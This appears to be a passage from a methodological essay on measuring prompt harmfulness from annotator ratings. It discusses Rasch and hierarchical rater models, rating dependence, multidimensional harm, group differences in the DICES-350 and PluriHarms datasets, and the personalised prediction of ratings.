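A problem arises when annotators from one group share a reaction to a particular prompt and flag it more or less often than their thresholds predict. A group that flags every prompt more readily causes no problem, because its members' thresholds account for the difference. In PluriHarms, Li and colleagues found small group differences that depended on the prompt's content. Race or ethnicity, sexual orientation and political affiliation each changed how strongly child harm raised an annotator's rating, with coefficients of 0.032 to 0.034.

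When annotators answer several questions about the same text, a general impression can influence all the answers, an effect called halo. Someone disgusted by a comment may rate it high for insult, dehumanisation and violence alike. *LLM Judges as Raters* measured halo in language models that marked essays on five criteria. Its measure was the average correlation left between the five scores after a many-facet model had accounted for the essay and the judge. Asking for each criterion in a separate call halved this correlation. PluriHarms has only one question per prompt, so this kind of halo can't arise there.

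One person's ratings of different prompts can also be linked. One cause is near-duplicate prompts, which PluriHarms limits by allowing at most two prompts from the same seed. *The Effects of Local Item Dependence on Estimates of Ability* identifies fatigue as another possible cause. Prompt order can matter too, but each PluriHarms annotator saw the prompts in a different random order, so these effects don't consistently favour any prompt. They can still distort thresholds, because if people become harder to shock as the session goes on, each person's estimated threshold is an average over the whole session.

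### When everyone reacts alike

Suppose an alarming word in a prompt raises every annotator's logit by the same amount, u, so the logit of a flag becomes h + u − t. With one question about one wording, h and u appear only as a sum. A request with h = 1.0 and an alarming wording that adds 0.5 therefore has the same probability of being flagged by any given annotator as a request with h = 1.5 and a neutral wording, and adding more annotators can't separate h from u.

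This is a problem only if we want to measure the underlying request. If we are filtering this exact prompt, we can count the reaction to its wording as part of its harmfulness. But if the prompt stands for a request that people could phrase in many ways, the wording adds error. The two versions of the nuclear-reactor request in PluriHarms had average ratings 15 points apart, which suggests that this error can be large.

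Exams have the same problem, because a student's essay is only one sample of how well the student writes. Patz, Junker and colleagues (2002), in *The Hierarchical Rater Model for Rated Test Items*, start from a formula that carries over to prompts:

error variance = (variance between wordings) / J + (variance from annotators) / (J × R)

Here J is the number of wordings and R is the number of annotators per wording. Suppose wordings of the same request typically differ by 0.5 logits, and 100 annotators can estimate one wording's position on the scale with a standard error of 0.22. The standard error for the request is then 0.55, and ten times as many annotators would reduce it only to about 0.50. Dividing the original 100 annotators among four wordings would reduce it to 0.33.

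### The design effect

Suppose that any two of n answers have a correlation of r that harmfulness and thresholds don't explain. The variance of their average is then larger than for independent answers by a factor of

1 + (n − 1)r

Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect. Dividing the number of answers by it gives the number of independent answers that would be equally informative. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect. If the answers fall into several groups that are independent of one another, n is the size of each group. The correlations in this table are illustrations, not estimates from the datasets.

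| Linked answers | r | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent answers | Standard error multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 annotators in five groups of 20 | 0.1 | 2.9 | about 34 | 1.70 |
| Ten questions to one annotator about one text | 0.3 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 1.92 |
| The 16 questions in DICES-350 | 0.3 | 5.5 | 2.9 | 2.35 |
| 150 prompts in 75 similar pairs | 0.3 | 1.3 | 115 | 1.14 |

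If the annotators came in five groups of 20, the standard error for a borderline prompt would rise from 0.22 to 0.37 logits. Two such prompts would then have to differ by more than a logit, instead of about 0.6, for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

Reliability falls too, but an analyst who assumes independence may not notice. In the earlier example, the prompts had a true standard deviation of 0.5 logits and a standard error of 0.25, which gave a reliability of 0.80. With a design effect of 2.9, the actual standard error is 0.43 and the reliability is 0.58. The usual calculation would give 0.86, because it counts the extra scatter in the estimates as real differences between prompts.

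A residual correlation of 0.1 implies fairly strong group reactions. We calculate that a group's typical shared reaction would have to move a borderline prompt by 0.7 logits. If the typical reaction were 0.35 logits, the size of the shift that Sachdeva and colleagues found when Black annotators judged comments about Black people, the correlation would be about 0.03, and the 100 annotators would provide as much information as about 65 independent ones.

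Recruiting more people from the same groups helps little. With a correlation of 0.1 within groups, a thousand annotators in five groups provide about as much information as 48 independent ones, and adding more annotators to those groups could never raise that number above 50. This assumes the groups are a sample of many possible groups. If the five groups are the only ones we care about and the panel has them in the right proportions, their shared reactions are part of what we want to measure, and the ordinary standard error is about right.

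In the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, if halo gave each annotator's ten answers about a comment a residual correlation of 0.3, the typical standard error of a comment's score would rise from half a logit to almost a full logit, and the reliability would fall from 0.94 to about 0.78.

Repeated scores from the same language model are an extreme case of dependent ratings. *LLM Judges as Raters* found that averaging repeated calls made a model's scores stable, but the models were still less accurate than a second trained human on three of four sets of English essays.

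### Finding dependence with Q3

The most common check for independence is Q3, which Wendy Yen proposed in 1984. The analyst fits the model, subtracts the predicted probability from each answer, and correlates the residuals. Yen correlated the residuals of two test questions across people. With safety ratings, we can correlate the residuals of two annotators across prompts to look for shared reactions, two questions across texts to look for halo, or two prompts across annotators to look for near-duplicates. The function *q3_statistic*, in an R package, calculates Q3 for raters as well as questions.

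Even when answers are independent, Q3 tends to be slightly negative. The fitted model makes each prompt's expected number of flags equal its actual number, so the residuals for that prompt add up to zero. If one annotator's residual is above zero, the others' must be below zero on average. According to Winsteps' *Table 23.99 Largest residual correlations for items*, Yen suggested correcting this by adding 1/(L − 1), where L is the number of test questions, or annotators here. The correction is 0.11 for ten annotators and 0.01 for 100.

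Researchers have used cut-offs for Q3 from 0.1 to 0.7, most often 0.2, usually without justification. For each of 204 conditions, Christensen and colleagues simulated 10,000 datasets with no dependence and recorded the largest Q3 correlation in each dataset. This maximum rose with the number of questions and fell with the number of people, so no single cut-off works for every dataset. The gap between the largest correlation and the average one was more stable. A gap above 0.2 suggested dependence, and gaps above 0.3 rarely occurred by chance.

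They also reanalysed teachers' ratings of nine hyperactive behaviours in 566 Danish schoolchildren. The average residual correlation was −0.12, almost exactly Yen's −1/8. "Blurts out answers" and "difficulty awaiting turn" correlated at 0.34, while "leaves seat" and "runs about or climbs excessively" correlated at 0.26. In simulations based on these data, the largest of the 36 correlations exceeded 0.24 only 1% of the time. A cut-off of 0.3 would have missed the second pair, although a child in class can hardly run about without leaving their seat.

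These simulations covered 10 to 20 questions and at least 200 people, so their cut-offs don't apply to PluriHarms. We calculate that with 100 annotators and 11,175 pairs of prompts, about 250 pairs would have correlations above 0.2 by chance, and the largest correlation would be close to 0.4. Christensen and colleagues recommend simulating data from the fitted model to find the right cut-off for each dataset.

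Average correlations are more useful for detecting shared group reactions. Five groups of 20 contain 950 same-group pairs of annotators. A residual correlation of 0.1 would be too small to distinguish from noise in any one pair, but the average for same-group pairs would exceed the average for other pairs by about 0.1, and chance would rarely move that difference by more than 0.01.

Q3 can't detect a reaction that all annotators share, because the estimate of harmfulness absorbs it. *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, in which Niu, Bradley and colleagues apply a many-facet Rasch model to DICES ratings, similarly warns that raters can be highly consistent while sharing a bias. A high Q3 also doesn't show why two prompts correlate. One may repeat the other, or both may involve a second kind of harm.

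### Correcting for dependence

The simplest remedy is to combine linked questions. For the hyperactivity ratings, adding the answers to each linked pair gave a better fit and more information than deleting questions. Another option is to keep the Rasch estimates and enlarge their standard errors. In 1999, Bock, Brennan and Muraki developed such a correction from the design effect.

A testlet model estimates the dependence instead. In testing, a testlet is a set of questions that belong together, for example because they concern the same reading passage. For annotators in groups, the model becomes

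logit P(flag) = h − t + g

where g is a random shift for each combination of group and prompt, shared by everyone in the group. For halo, g belongs to one annotator and one text, and all the questions about that text share it. The analyst assumes that the shifts average zero and estimates how widely they vary. If they hardly vary, we are back to the ordinary Rasch model. Models designed specifically for halo are recent. Eckes and Jin (2022) applied one, which Jin and Chiu had developed, to two writing assessments.

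*The Rater Bundle Model* (Wilson and Hoskens, 2001) treats all the ratings of the same piece of work as a bundle. It adds parameters for agreement between raters beyond what the work's quality and the raters' thresholds predict. Suppose two annotators each have a 50% chance of flagging a prompt. If their ratings were independent, they would agree half the time. If a parameter doubled the odds of agreement, they would agree 67% of the time. Wilson and Hoskens found that a many-facet model, which ignores this dependence, underestimates error and overestimates reliability.

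The bundle model suits small panels because it needs a separate parameter for every pair of annotators, which means 4,950 parameters for 100 annotators. In *Item response models for local dependence among multiple ratings*, Wang, Su and Qiu call it difficult to manage once more than two raters grade an item on a scale with several categories. *Rater effect comparability in local independence and rater bundle models* (2014) compared a testlet version with an ordinary Rasch model on real data and reported that the testlet version diagnosed rater severity more accurately. The two models gave consistent results in checks for inaccurate raters and for raters who overuse the middle of the scale. But the raters' true severities are unknown in real data, so the claim of greater accuracy depends on the testlet version being the better model.

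### The hierarchical rater model

Patz and colleagues split the process into two stages. Each piece of work has an unobserved "ideal rating", the score that a perfectly consistent and unbiased rater would give. The student's ability determines how likely each ideal rating is. Real raters then scatter around it:

P(rating k) is proportional to e^( −(k − i − b)² / (2v²) )

Here i is the ideal rating, b is the rater's bias and v is the rater's inconsistency. One rater in a Florida mathematics assessment had a bias of −0.25 and an inconsistency of 0.72. If an answer's ideal rating is 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, we calculate that this rater has a 52% chance of giving it a 2 and a 32% chance of giving it a 1.

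Extra raters help to estimate the ideal rating more precisely but add no other information about the student. The standard error for the student's ability can therefore never be smaller than if we knew every ideal rating. A many-facet model has no such limit, so with enough raters it would seem to measure ability perfectly from a single essay.

Patz and colleagues compared the two models by simulating 500 students who answered five questions, with three raters for each answer. The table shows the 95% intervals for five of the students.

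| Student's position in the simulated group | True ability | Many-facet model | Hierarchical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −5.64 | −4.11 to −1.97 | −6.46 to −2.28 |
| Lower quartile | −1.53 | −2.67 to −0.91 | −3.57 to −0.80 |
| Median | −0.13 | −1.36 to −0.10 | −2.03 to 0.15 |
| Upper quartile | 1.21 | 0.81 to 2.06 | 0.35 to 2.39 |
| Highest | 6.03 | 1.98 to 3.78 | 1.89 to 6.12 |

The hierarchical intervals are 1.6 to 2.4 times as wide as the many-facet intervals, and they contain all five true values. The many-facet intervals miss the true values for the lowest and highest students by more than a logit. The comparison favors the hierarchical model because Patz and colleagues generated the data from it. Part of the difference also comes from the many-facet model compressing the whole ability scale, which they attribute to two inconsistent raters.

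The Florida data contain real ratings from 38 raters, who marked 557 students' answers to 11 questions, with six ratings per answer. For the five students whose results the paper prints, the hierarchical model's intervals averaged 2.47 logits wide with three questions and two ratings per answer. Using all 11 questions reduced the average to 1.71. Tripling the ratings to six per answer then reduced it only to 1.69, and two of the five intervals became wider. If all the ratings had been independent, tripling them should have cut the width by about 40%.

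The hierarchical model also fitted the Florida data far better, even after a penalty for its 38 additional parameters. But those parameters mostly describe how consistent each rater is, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from accounting for dependence. Song, LeBeau and Lee (2022) also found that, when two raters scored each answer, the hierarchical model consistently estimated ability better than a partial credit model with varying discrimination.

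The model's main practical drawback is the amount of computation it requires, because it needs a separate unobserved variable for each question. *The Hierarchical Rater Thresholds Model for Multiple Raters and Multiple Items* (Molenaar, Uluman and colleagues, 2021) offers a version that standard software can fit more quickly, and demonstrates it on ten questions, four raters and 150 students.

### Experts or scoring machines?

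Rasch proponents reply that more ratings can contain more information. In *The Hierarchical Rater Model from a Rasch Perspective*, Linacre distinguishes two ways of thinking about raters. If they are independent experts, each with their own view of the right rating, every rating adds information, as another test question would, and a many-facet model is appropriate. If they are scoring machines that should all produce the same "true" rating, extra ratings only check that the machines work. Linacre admits that real raters are somewhere in between, because they are told both to use their expertise and to conform.

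He also objects that the hierarchical model treats the distances between scores as equal and that a very lenient rater's most likely score can lie above the top of the scale. The model leaves out these impossible scores instead of adding their probability to the top category, which makes lenient raters look even more lenient than they are.

PluriHarms annotators were closer to Linacre's experts, since the instructions asked them to use their own values, while moderators who apply a company's detailed guidelines are closer to scoring machines. But instructions can't guarantee independence, because twenty people with similar backgrounds may use their own values and still react alike. The residual correlations therefore need checking even on a panel of experts.

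Much of the dispute also depends on what the ratings are supposed to measure. Patz and colleagues want to estimate a student's ability beyond the particular answers the raters read. Linacre's argument holds if the goal is to measure how harmful one particular prompt is, because each independent annotator adds information about that prompt. It fails if the goal is to measure how harmful a request is across its possible wordings, since even a hundred independent experts who have read only one wording can't tell how people would react to the others.

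## What does a single scale hide when harm is of several kinds?

A Rasch model gives each prompt one number, but a prompt can be harmful in more than one way, and annotators may disagree about which kind of harm is worse. Suppose each prompt has two harmfulness values, h₁ for violence and h₂ for fraud. Each annotator gives the two kinds their own weights, w₁ and w₂:

logit P(flag) = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ − t

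An ordinary Rasch fit has room for only one h per prompt. It picks the value that makes the expected number of flags equal the actual number, and that number depends mostly on the prompt's average logit across the panel. Averaging the equation over annotators replaces each person's weights with the panel's average weights, W₁ and W₂. If the average threshold is zero, the fitted harmfulness is therefore roughly

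h ≈ W₁h₁ + W₂h₂

The single scale combines the two kinds of harm, and the annotators on the panel determine how much each kind counts. For example, suppose each prompt has a value for violence and a value for fraud. Prompt A is purely violent, with values (2, 0), and prompt B is purely fraudulent, with values (0, 2). One group of annotators cares mostly about violence, with weights (1, 0.2), and the other cares mostly about fraud, with weights (0.2, 1). All annotators have a threshold of 0.

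| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Violence-focused group | 2.00 | 0.40 |
| Fraud-focused group | 0.40 | 2.00 |
| Pool with 70% violence-focused annotators | 1.52 | 0.88 |
| Pool with 30% violence-focused annotators | 0.88 | 1.52 |

The two pools rank the prompts in opposite orders, although the prompts are the same and no annotator has changed their mind. The composite is only approximate because the logistic curve flattens towards its ends. In the first pool, 80% of annotators would flag A and 68% would flag B. If the rest of the prompts were evenly split between the two kinds, a Rasch fit would put A at 1.36 logits and B at 0.77. The estimated gap of 0.59 logits matches neither group's view, since one group puts A 1.6 logits above B and the other puts it 1.6 logits below.

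Recruiting more annotators from the same pool doesn't solve this. It only reduces the standard error of the distance, from about 0.33 logits with 100 annotators to 0.03 with 10,000. Two companies could each recruit 10,000 people, one from the first pool and one from the second, and both be right about their own pool. The first company would be practically certain that A is more harmful, and the second would be just as certain that B is.

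Thresholds depend on the mix of prompts in the same way. If 80% of the prompts were like A and 20% like B, the violence-focused group would flag 82% of them and the fraud-focused group 66%. The model would give the first group thresholds about 0.9 logits lower, even though both groups have the same threshold in the equation. In DICES-350, according to Aroyo and colleagues, nearly 22% of the conversations are about race, 14% about politics and 7% about medicine. Someone who is strict about racial content and relaxed about medical advice would look stricter in DICES-350 than in a set of medical questions.

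### When one unsafe answer is enough

In DICES-350, a single "Yes" is enough to make a conversation's overall label unsafe, so harms don't average out. Suppose an annotator answers two questions, one about violence and one about fraud, with a threshold of 2 on each. Prompt A, at (2, 0), gets at least one "Yes" 56% of the time, while a prompt at (1, 1) gets one 47% of the time. A composite with equal weights would put the two prompts at the same point, but the single-"Yes" rule makes an unsafe label more likely when the harm is concentrated in one kind.

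It also gives more weight to kinds of harm that have more questions, although nobody chose those weights deliberately. Eight of the 16 questions are about harmful content and only one is about misinformation. In the earlier example, where each question has an independent 5% chance of a "Yes", the harmful-content questions alone would make 34% of conversations unsafe, while the misinformation question would make 5% unsafe.

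Two groups can also agree on the overall label for different reasons. One may object to the violence in a conversation and the other to a racial stereotype. The separate answers preserve this difference. Aroyo and colleagues also provide combined labels for harmful content, unfair bias and policy violations, so an analyst could fit a Rasch model to each category and compare each annotator's thresholds across categories.

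### Which group differences matter?

A difference between groups doesn't always mean that one scale isn't enough. In the simplest case, one group has higher thresholds for everything, and the Rasch model can handle this uniform shift. In differential rater functioning, a group has a different threshold for only one kind of content. If groups give different weights to the kinds of harm, the gap between them also grows with the amount of harm. This is full multidimensionality, and it needn't involve groups, since every annotator could have their own weights.

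The table shows the second group's logit minus the first group's for three prompts. The first two rows assume a threshold difference of one logit, and the last uses the weights from the example above.

| Pattern | Mild violence (1, 0) | Serious violence (2, 0) | Serious fraud (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform shift | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Higher threshold for violence only | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
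| Different weights | −0.8 | −1.6 | +1.6 |

If one group of annotators has a higher threshold for calling prompts harmful, and the difference is the same for every kind of harm, both groups rank all prompts identically. If its threshold is higher only for violence, the groups agree on the order within each kind of harm but may disagree when comparing a violent prompt with a fraudulent one. If the groups give different weights to violence and fraud, they can also disagree on the order of prompts that each involve both.

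In DICES-350, trust and safety experts seem to differ from the crowd mostly in having a lower threshold for calling a conversation unsafe. They disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of the conversations. In 30% the experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe", and in 4% the labels were reversed. If the experts ranked the conversations as the crowd did and only had a lower threshold, every disagreement would be of the first kind. The 4%, about 14 conversations, may reflect a real difference in ranking, although some of them may be borderline cases or mistakes.

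We can't distinguish these patterns from the spread of answers to a single prompt. Shi and colleagues mention a PluriHarms prompt about covertly favouring job applicants from prestigious universities. Its ratings covered the whole slider from 0 to 100, with an average of 51. Annotators may have had different general thresholds for calling something harmful, or they may have disagreed specifically about whether unfair hiring is a harm. We would need their answers to other prompts to tell which.

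### Looking for a second dimension

The standard test for a second dimension uses the same residuals as Q3. If one scale is enough, the residuals should have no pattern. A principal component analysis finds the pattern that accounts for the largest share of the correlations between prompts. An eigenvalue of 3 means that this pattern accounts for as much variance as three prompts' residuals.

*The effectiveness of weighted least squares means and variance adjusted based fit* lists three rules of thumb from earlier research, which take an eigenvalue above 1.4, 1.5 or 2.0 as a sign of a second dimension. It also cites the view that no fixed cut-off works everywhere. For tables like PluriHarms, these cut-offs would be badly misleading, because even pure noise produces some correlations by chance, and the analysis picks out the strongest combination of them. Dobriban and Owen (2017), in *Deterministic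 parallel analysis*, give the formula for the largest eigenvalue that noise produces in a big table with n people and p questions:

largest noise eigenvalue ≈ (1 + √(p/n))²

The cut-off of 1.5 was meant for 500 people and 30 questions, where the formula gives 1.55. The formula gives 4.9 for PluriHarms, which has 100 annotators and 150 prompts, and 8.0 for DICES-350. An analyst who used a cut-off of 2 would find a second dimension in both datasets even if there wasn't one.

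Parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965, compares each component with its counterpart in random data instead of with a fixed cut-off. In a common version, the analyst shuffles each prompt's answers among the annotators, which destroys any link between prompts, and repeats the analysis on the shuffled table. After 19 shuffles, the analyst accepts a component only if it is stronger than its counterpart in all 19. For a Rasch model, simulating tables from the fitted model, as Christensen and colleagues did for Q3, is better than shuffling.

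This avoids most false alarms but can easily miss a real second dimension. Dobriban (2017), in *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA*, proved that under certain conditions parallel analysis reliably finds large components but misses smaller ones. In theory, a pattern stands out from noise only if its eigenvalue with unlimited annotators would exceed 1 + √(p/n). This limit is 2.2 for a table the size of PluriHarms. Suppose 30 of the 150 prompts are about fraud, and annotators' thresholds for fraud differ from their general thresholds with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits. We calculate that this pattern would be almost exactly at the limit. The test would often miss it, even though a typical annotator's chance of flagging a borderline fraud prompt would differ by about 12 percentage points from what their general threshold implies.

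A strong first factor makes this worse, an effect Dobriban calls shadowing. Shuffling keeps all the variance in each prompt's answers, including the part that comes from annotators' general thresholds. The shuffled tables therefore look noisier than they should, and the cutoff for detecting the next factor is too high. In Dobriban and Owen's simulations with two factors, the method detected the weaker one easily until the stronger one was about five times as large, and no longer detected it at about seven times. Raw safety ratings probably have a dominant factor of this kind because some annotators flag much more than others, so it is important to analyse the residuals instead.

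Dobriban and Owen's similar remedy is to subtract the strongest factor and then recalculate the threshold for the next. But each subtraction lowers the threshold, so the process may not stop. On genetic data from 1,043 people, ordinary parallel analysis found 212 factors, a version without random shuffling found 122, the version with subtraction found 1,042, and a more cautious version with subtraction found 4. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) says that even the improved versions remain sensitive to large signals. An estimate of the number of kinds of harm would therefore depend heavily on the method.

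Some analysts add a test on individuals. *Rasch analysis of the self-reported PedsQL™ 4.0 Generic Core Scales*, a study of a questionnaire on children's quality of life, describes the usual procedure. The analyst takes the questions at the two extremes of the first residual component, estimates each person's position separately from each set, and counts the people whose two estimates differ significantly. If clearly more than 5% do, one scale isn't enough. On a panel of 100 annotators, at least 11 would need significantly different estimates for the 95% confidence interval to exclude 5%.

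This test is weak when the sets of prompts are short. With 20 prompts in each set, we calculate that an annotator's two thresholds would have to differ by about 1.4 logits to be significant. The test can also exaggerate the difference, because the analyst chooses the two sets to differ as much as possible in the same data that is then tested. Choosing the sets using half of the annotators and testing them on the other half would avoid this.

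### Testing specific kinds of harm

A test is much more powerful if the analyst already knows which groups and kinds of content to compare. The model then gets an extra term for each combination:

logit P(flag) = h − t − d(group, kind)

Suppose two groups of 50 annotators differ by 0.35 logits, the shift Sachdeva and colleagues found, on only 30 of 150 prompts. The principal component would have about a seventh of the strength needed to distinguish it from noise. The extra term would have a standard error of about 0.09 logits if everyone in a group shifted equally, or 0.14 if individual shifts varied around the group's average with a standard deviation of 0.5. The test would probably detect the difference in both cases.

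The drawback is that someone has to name the groups and the kinds of harm in advance. People who care more about fraud than violence may not share an age, a race or a political party. Testing every combination also produces false positives, so the two approaches work best together.

### How a good fit can hide a reversed order

A minority of annotators can rank prompts in the opposite order from the majority without making the model's overall fit look bad. If only 10 of the 100 annotators in the earlier example are fraud-focused and the other 90 are violence-focused, and half of the prompts are like A and half like B, the panel flags A 85% of the time and B 63% of the time. The Rasch model therefore puts A 1.2 logits above B, even though the ten fraud-focused annotators flag A 60% of the time and B 88%.

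We calculate that their expected infit would be 1.32, which is within the looser of the usual upper limits (1.5) and just above the stricter one (1.3). Their expected outfit would be 1.57, slightly above even the looser limit. The prompts would appear to fit the model perfectly, with an average infit and outfit of 1, because all annotators have the same estimated threshold on average. Knowing each annotator's group and using the correct probabilities would raise the probability that the model gives to a typical answer by only about 2%.

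Overall fit is an average over answers, and the minority contributes only a tenth of them, so the single scale predicts the panel's answers nearly as well as the correct model does. But if it is used to decide whether fraud is worse than violence, it gives the opposite of the answer that the ten people in the minority would give. To find these ten, an analyst would have to check whether the annotators with the highest infit agree with one another, as suggested earlier for those with low discriminations.

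### One conversation in DICES

The most striking example in the two datasets is the exchange about the lynching tree, which 59% of raters called unsafe. The share was 36% among White raters, 70% among Black raters and 64% among the rest, but a single scale would place the exchange according to the overall share.

The result depends on how many people from each group took part. If each group answered as it did here, but the panel were 60% White and 13% Black, roughly their shares of the US population, only 48% would call the exchange unsafe and the majority label would change to "not unsafe".

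The gap of 1.4 logits between Black and White raters has a standard error of about 0.6, so chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large in a conversation chosen in advance. But Homan and colleagues picked this one as an illustration, and among 350 conversations we would expect about eight with a gap this large even if the groups had identical views. The gap alone therefore doesn't prove that the groups differ on this conversation. A real difference is plausible given the subject, since Homan and colleagues connect Black raters' response to generations of racist violence.

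Part of the gap could also be a uniform shift across conversations. Homan and colleagues found no clear effect of race by itself across all their data, but the rate of "unsafe" ratings rose more for Black raters than for White raters between the first phase and the one that produced DICES-350. The gap on this conversation is therefore best compared with the average gap on all 350.

They mention a model term that would help by letting the effect of race differ between conversations, but none of the eight models whose fit they compare includes it. Some of the models let the effect of race vary with the degree of harm, but a conversation about lynching and one about bomb-making can be equally harmful and still divide people differently. Race could therefore have large effects on particular topics even if it has no clear effect on average.

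In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) looked for groups with distinctive views across all 350 conversations. They divided the agreement within each group by its agreement with everyone else, so a ratio above 1 means that members agree more with one another than with outsiders. To test whether the ratios could be due to chance, they repeatedly shuffled the demographic profiles among the raters and recalculated the ratios, which accounts for each rater having given many ratings.

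Neither age nor gender made a significant difference on its own. The highest ratio was 1.26 for White men, followed by 1.20 for Latine women and 1.14 for all Latine raters. Of these three, only the ratio for White men, a group of just nine raters, remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute the White men's agreement to their strong preference for "safe", which they chose almost three times as often as "unsafe". Across all raters, the ratio was about two to one. A Rasch model would treat this preference as a higher threshold for choosing "unsafe", so the clearest group effect in the study may not involve a different ranking of harm. A measure of agreement can't distinguish a higher threshold from a different ranking.

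Asian women had a ratio of 0.54 and White women 0.75, so the women in each group agreed less with one another than with people outside it. Race and gender evidently don't capture all of the structure in the ratings. Giving each demographic group its own scale could therefore combine people with very different views and separate people who agree.

### Small interactions in PluriHarms

Li and colleagues tested many more traits, but most of the effects they found would only shift annotators' thresholds. Annotators who had more experience of toxic content online or used social media more often gave higher ratings. More educated, male and liberal annotators gave lower ones. Traits alone explained 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% when the model also included combinations of traits. All of these effects apply equally to every prompt, so they don't change the order of prompts.

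Interactions between traits and content can change the order. Li and colleagues list 21 significant ones. Annotators who scored higher on a psychological factor that contrasts power and authority with universalism and benevolence gave more weight to sexual content (0.036, the largest coefficient) and less to child harm (−0.033) and fairness (−0.021). As in the example with violence and fraud, the same trait raises the weight of one kind of harm and lowers that of another.

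The team standardised all the variables, so a coefficient of 0.036 is the extra change in the rating, in standard deviations, when both the trait and the content feature are one standard deviation above average. On a slider from 0 to 100, the standard deviation can't exceed about 50 points, so the extra change is less than 2 points.

But standardised coefficients can make an effect on rare content look smaller than it is. White annotators gave more weight to child harm than other annotators did, with a coefficient of 0.034. If child harm were a yes/no feature present in 5% of prompts and 70% of the panel were White, the difference between White and other annotators would be 0.34 standard deviations larger for prompts with child harm than for the rest. That would be about 10 points on the slider if the ratings had a standard deviation of 30. An effect of this size could easily reverse the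 order of two prompts with similar scores, while explaining almost none of the variance across all 150 prompts.

The significance tests are less reliable than they look. There are hundreds of possible pairs of traits and features, so some would be significant by chance, though nine of the 21 have p-values below 0.001. More seriously, the model appears to treat almost 15,000 ratings as independent evidence about traits, although only 100 people supplied them. A coefficient of 0.034 would be only about two standard errors from zero if individual annotators' responses to child harm varied with a standard deviation of 0.17 in the same units, and it wouldn't be significant if they varied more.

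Small interactions with measured traits also don't rule out large differences between individuals, because people of the same age, race and politics can weigh harms differently. Researchers can test for these differences by predicting each annotator's ratings, without a theory of what causes them.

### Does personalised prediction require several kinds of harm?

Li and colleagues and Shi and colleagues both tested how well AI models predict individual ratings of 50 held-out PluriHarms prompts. They measured average absolute error on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.20 equals 20 points on the slider. Shi and colleagues report that any method that predicts the same score for everyone has an error of at least 0.2057. The main version of their own model, which personalises its predictions for each annotator, had an error of 0.166.

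Shi and colleagues calculated the limit from the test ratings themselves, by giving each prompt the median of its actual ratings, with a small adjustment for missing answers. The median minimises the absolute error, so no other single score can do better. A method that has to predict the ratings without seeing them will do worse, so the limit is lower than the error one gets when predicting individuals from group ratings. Shared predictions from the main version of their own model had an error of 0.228.

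A personalised error below 0.2057 therefore shows that annotators differ in predictable ways. It doesn't show that they rank prompts differently, because a method that used only each person's threshold could also get below that limit.

It is hard to tell how Shi and colleagues' model gains its advantage. It receives only ten demographic facts about each annotator, and traits explained little of the variance in Li and colleagues' analysis. Most combinations of ten facts are probably unique on a panel of 100, so a model trained on other ratings by the same people could learn to identify them. This might explain the error of 0.164 for the version trained on human ratings, but not why the main version did almost as well after training on rankings made by language models. The result for Kimi-K3, a general-purpose language model, is easier to interpret because the model was given examples of each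 annotator's own ratings. Its error was 0.168.

Neither paper's main comparison includes the obvious baseline, which would use only each prompt's position and each annotator's threshold. We can roughly estimate its performance. If disagreement about a prompt follows a bell curve, errors of 0.206 and 0.166 correspond to standard deviations between annotators of 26 and 21 points. A constant shift for each annotator, with a standard deviation of 15 points across annotators, would be enough to explain the difference.

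The actual shifts seem to be almost that large. Ghafouri and colleagues found a 13-point gap between more and less consistent annotators and a correlation of −0.65, which together imply that annotators' average ratings have a standard deviation of about 13 points. Correcting for these differences alone would lower the error from 0.206 to about 0.18, two thirds of the way to 0.166.

The AI models had a harder task, however, because they had to judge each prompt's position from its text. Kimi-K3's shared predictions had an error of 0.235. By the same calculation, adding a personal shift of 13 points would reduce this only to about 0.21, whereas giving Kimi-K3 personal examples reduced it to 0.168. Annotators may therefore differ in more than their thresholds. But the examples could also have shown Kimi-K3 how each person uses the slider, or helped it judge the prompts better.

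An analyst could separate these explanations by predicting each annotator's ratings of the 50 prompts in stages, using the other annotators' ratings to place each prompt on the scale. The first stage would use only the prompt's position, the second would add the annotator's threshold, and the third would add how widely that annotator spreads their ratings. The fourth would give each annotator a separate threshold for each kind of harm, estimated from the other 100 prompts. Only better predictions at the fourth stage would be evidence that a single scale hides something about harm.

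## Is an annotator's threshold an error or a view, and which models keep it?

Suppose only five annotators rate a prompt, and four flag it. All five have a threshold of −1.5, so they flag much more readily than average. Their flag rate of 80% puts the prompt 1.39 logits above their threshold, at a harmfulness of −0.11. The Rasch model then predicts that an average annotator would flag it only 47% of the time, so the correction has turned a clearly harmful prompt into a borderline one.

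Whether the correction is an improvement depends on why these five people flag so readily. If they are just cautious, it removes the effect of who happened to rate the prompt. If they recognise threats that others miss, it replaces an informed judgement with an estimate of what less informed people would have thought. The flags would be the same in either case, so the ratings alone can't show which explanation is right.

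Researchers from measurement theory usually adjust for the threshold. Kennedy and colleagues do so to keep a comment's score from depending on who labeled it. The opposing view, called perspectivism, is that disagreement between annotators is often information and that researchers should preserve it. Xu and Jurgens (2026) review more than 110 papers on the subject in *Beyond Consensus*. They note, for example, that community insiders label gang-related language differently from academic annotators. They argue that merging annotators' labels into a consensus can average away minority views, so the decision to merge is moral as well as technical. But they don't treat every deviation as a view, and cite a study in which annotators contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four tasks.

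Sachdeva and colleagues reply that Rasch models suit perspectivism well. A Rasch fit gives an estimate of each annotator's threshold, information that a majority vote discards. They call this estimate a direct measure of the annotator's perspective. Kennedy and colleagues also feed the threshold into the language model that predicts ratings from a comment's text. Users of that model can enter a low threshold to get the ratings that a person who flags readily would probably give.

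This answers only part of the objection. The harmfulness score still reflects the average annotator's standard, because the panel sets the zero point, and a company that downloads only the scores won't see the thresholds. The hate-speech team also excluded annotators with extreme thresholds, so its analysis leaves out some of the most unusual perspectives. A single threshold also can't represent specialised knowledge. If five insiders on a panel of 100 have ordinary thresholds but are the only ones to recognise a coded threat, the prompt gets five flags and a harmfulness of about −2.9, and the model gives those flags a low probability.

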